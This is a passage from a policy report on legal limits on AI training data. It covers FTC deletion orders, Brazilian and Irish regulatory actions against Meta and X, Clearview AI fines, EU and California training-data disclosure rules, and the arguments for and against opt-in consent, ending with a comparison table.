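In January 2021 the FTC applied the same remedy to Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that one commissioner welcomed the order as a "course correction", because the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built from improperly obtained data. The next year the FTC acted against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes allegations that the company had collected data from children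 as young as eight through its Kurbo health app without their parents' consent.

These deletion orders go further than an opt-out from training, which leaves existing models unchanged. CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* notes that the FTC could in principle use the same power against a large language model. But a regulator may reasonably hesitate to do so over a small part of the training data. The maker of a photo app can retrain a small facial recognition model fairly cheaply, while deleting a large language model could destroy a product that millions of people use.

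Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without telling the users. Clarifai certified in April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid paid no fine. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the settlement bans OkCupid and Match Group from misrepresenting how they share personal data.

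On 30 March 2026, the day the FTC filed that settlement, one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, told a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the commission might stop requiring deletion. A company deciding in late 2026 whether to train on doubtful data would have less reason to fear a deletion order than it did in 2022.

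### Brazil and Ireland

Two privacy regulators acted while training was under way or about to start. On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. The authority objected that Meta had told users too little, made it hard to refuse, and included children's data without adequate safeguards.

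The ban lasted about two months. The authority lifted it on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and leave out data from accounts of people under 18 while the authority considered the matter. Meta could again train on adults' public posts unless they objected. The lasting gains were better notice and an easier opt-out, though teenagers were protected without having to object.

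Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court in August 2024 for training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. The training had begun on 7 May, but many users had no opt-out setting until July. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September, and the commission ended the case.

This protected people who had never opened X's settings, which an opt-out can't do. But it covered less than three months of processing, and it applied only to the data, not to any version of Grok already trained on it. In April 2025, the commission opened a broader inquiry into Grok's training on European posts.

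Both regulators acted quickly by legal standards, and each case involved a company with users and staff in the region. Neither case established that training on public posts always requires consent. When Meta began training in the EU in 2025, a court in Cologne allowed it to continue, partly because users could object.

A purpose limit can be narrower and last longer. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long. Amazon paid $25 million, and the resulting order bars it from training its algorithms on recordings it has to delete. Blocking a crawler would not have helped, because Amazon already had the recordings.

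### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photos of faces from public websites and sells police a tool for searching them. It converts each face into a numerical code that its software can match with a new picture. This differs from training a language model, but Clearview is a good test of what regulators can do about a scraper that resists them.

In 2022 the privacy regulators of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete their residents' data. The French authority added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it complied. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU privacy law doesn't apply to it. Meanwhile, it says its collection has grown from about three billion images in 2020 to more than 50 billion.

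Clearview conceded more in the United States, where it does business. In 2022, it settled a case brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the country, and to deny Illinois police access for five years. These terms restricted who could use the data more than they restricted what Clearview collected.

In 2025, a judge in a separate class action over Clearview's scraping approved a settlement that gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. Those people will receive more if the company grows by scraping more faces.

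### What the disclosures contain

A duty to disclose training data could make other limits easier to enforce, if a photographer could find out from the disclosure whether a developer had taken her work. The duty itself does not stop a developer from using anything.

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new AI models to publish summaries of their training data. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing models without meaningful summaries. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could begin to impose fines. The timing suggests that the prospect of a fine did more to prompt publication than the duty alone.

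In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists types of source, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, but names no domains.

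According to the summary, OpenAI uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude. The summary doesn't specify how much text this removed or whether listed sites are always excluded.

The summaries are also hard to find, and AIAL researchers came across some only by accident. Maynard compared 11 model entries from nine providers and credits the summaries with creating the first comparable record of source types. But the size bands are broad, and readers can't identify individual works from them.

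California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs and names no dataset, though it states that the data may include personal information and copyrighted material.

The summary also gives 2021 as the year OpenAI first used its datasets to develop its systems. OpenAI had already published GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably refers only to the later systems that the law covers, but the summary doesn't identify them.

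Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law has no penalty or enforcement mechanism of its own, as Davis+Gilbert points out, so developers have little reason to disclose more.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's training-transparency law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure. LawAI notes that if California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will have a harder time arguing that the law exposes trade secrets. But a summary that reveals no secrets may not tell rightsholders much.

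Requiring developers to answer individual copyright holders' questions would help the photographer more. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). OpenAI pointed to its partnerships with news organisations, but those don't help a photographer who has no partnership and wants to know whether one picture was used.

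### The case for moving the burden

Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt of Stanford argued in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) that data collection should be opt-in instead of the default. They want rules to cover the whole data supply chain, from collection to the finished model. They also suggest intermediaries that could negotiate for many people at once.

Their best evidence is Apple's 2021 rule that apps must ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. King has cited estimates that 80% to 90% of people refuse when asked. Under the advertising industry's opt-out scheme, only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from people who had opted out. The first figure counts people and the second counts ad impressions, and Apple's wording may encourage refusal, but the gap is far too large to support the idea that people who don't opt out are content to be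 tracked.

In *The Great Scrape* (2024), the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that mass scraping of personal data conflicts with nearly every basic principle of privacy law, including consent, purpose limits and data minimisation. A person who posts something publicly may expect a few hundred readers, and hasn't agreed to let a company copy it along with billions of other posts.

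They don't want to ban scraping altogether, because journalists and researchers depend on it. They would make the legality of each use depend on whether it serves the public interest and what safeguards come with it. This would help the tenant whose sister posted about his eviction, since he can't opt out of training on her posts. But regulators would have to make many difficult judgements about which uses qualify.

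A developer can run one filter over its whole dataset, whereas each photographer has to find out about the developer, its crawler and its settings. Having millions of people do this separately is wasteful even if they all succeed.

### The case against

Developers reply that they don't need permission. OpenAI said in a January 2024 statement, *OpenAI and journalism*, that training is fair use and that it offers an opt-out because "it's the right thing to do". Its October 2026 announcement backing a shared robots.txt token is consistent with that view, since a voluntary signal leaves developers free to use anything whose owner hasn't opted out.

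Alsup's ruling supports the fair-use argument, at least for books that a developer has bought. But it is one trial court's interpretation of existing American law. It doesn't show that legislators would be wrong to require payment or consent, and it doesn't protect a developer that pirates its copies.

The cost to small developers is a more serious objection. At HarperCollins' price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, which OpenAI might be able to afford but a university could not. A general licensing rule could therefore leave the largest companies with the best data. Disclosure duties can also burden small firms. Goodwin warns that California's may apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

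Some researchers have partly avoided the problem by training on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of such text and reports that two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. That is a respectable result for a small team, though Llama 2 was already two years old. An open licence permits reuse in general, so it doesn't show that the author had AI training in mind.

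The objection applies to some limits more than others. A ban on pirate libraries requires a researcher to avoid a few well-known sites, and writing a summary of sources takes some staff time. Only a broad consent rule would require negotiating with thousands of people.

Small languages have the most to lose from an opt-in rule. In the five central European countries that Lawenda studied, 98.7% of the reachable sites had no AI training opt-out. A developer would have to leave out nearly all of these sites until their owners agreed, and the default effect suggests that most would never act. Developers could still use a great deal of old and openly licensed text in English, but much less in Slovak.

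In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), researchers in Norway trained Norwegian models with and without various protected works to measure how much leaving them out affected performance. Books and newspapers improved the results across a range of Norwegian tests, while fiction may have made them worse. The researchers suggested that such measurements could help set compensation for authors. For a language with a few million speakers, a national library or a collecting society could plausibly negotiate one licence for much of the useful text, which would be much easier than asking every website.

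### Where the limits fail

Limits on collectors often take effect after training. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in early 2021, and authors were due their first payments in late 2026. A developer can train several generations of models in that time.

Companies can also treat a penalty as a cost of doing business. Suppose buying and scanning a book costs $20, while being penalized for pirating it costs $3,000. Piracy is then cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is below 20/3,000, or about 0.7%. By that measure, the Anthropic settlement is a strong reason to buy registered books, but a much weaker reason to avoid pirating books outside the American registration system, whose owners received nothing from it. Anthropic could also afford the total, as it announced a $13 billion investment round in the same week as the settlement terms.

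The same arithmetic applies to regulatory fines. If a developer expects a 10% chance of a fine worth 3% of its turnover, the expected cost is 0.3% of turnover. A larger maximum fine or more investigations would raise that figure.

A company can keep collecting data from countries where it has no office and few assets to seize, as Clearview has done. Developers with European customers are easier to reach, because the EU can restrict the sale of their models. Even when regulators can reach a company, a limit depends on officials being willing to enforce it. Brazil's authority reversed its decision in two months, and the FTC may be giving up its strongest remedy.

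The table compares these limits with opt-outs and blocking. The third column describes what happens when the people whose data is at stake do nothing and no one acts for them.

| Measure | Who must act | If nobody acts | Routes covered | Can outsiders see a breach? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference signal | Site owner or host | Data stays available for training | Crawls of that site, and datasets if the developer checks them | Visits by declared crawlers, but not training | Very little for the owner |
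| Do-not-train registry | Rightsholder | Data stays available | Datasets whose users check the registry | Rarely | Time spent finding and listing copies |
| Platform setting | Account holder | Usually, the company may train | That company's own user data | Almost never | A few minutes per account |
| Crawler blocking | Site owner or network | Pages stay open | Direct crawling of that site | Only if the site recognises the bot | Protection fees, lost readers, blocked researchers |
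| Source ban | Collector | The source remains off limits | Copies from that source | Mostly through lawsuits or leaks | Buying the material or doing without it |
| Consent or licence rule | Collector, then rightsholder | No training | Every use the rule covers | Only with access to records | Payments and negotiation; less data for small languages |
| Data minimisation and purpose limits | Collector | The limit still applies | Personal data, including posts by other people | Mainly by regulators | Less data and more compliance work |
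| Disclosure duty | Collector | Training continues, with a public summary | Most routes, in general terms | A missing summary is visible; a false one is hard to detect | Staff time and possible loss of trade secrets |
| Deletion order | Regulator or court | Data and models remain | The data and models in the order | Outsiders mostly rely on the company's certificate | Rebuilding or losing a model |
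| Damages | Rightsholders who sue | No payment | Works that qualify for the claim | Only if evidence of copying emerges | Legal fees, then a payout |
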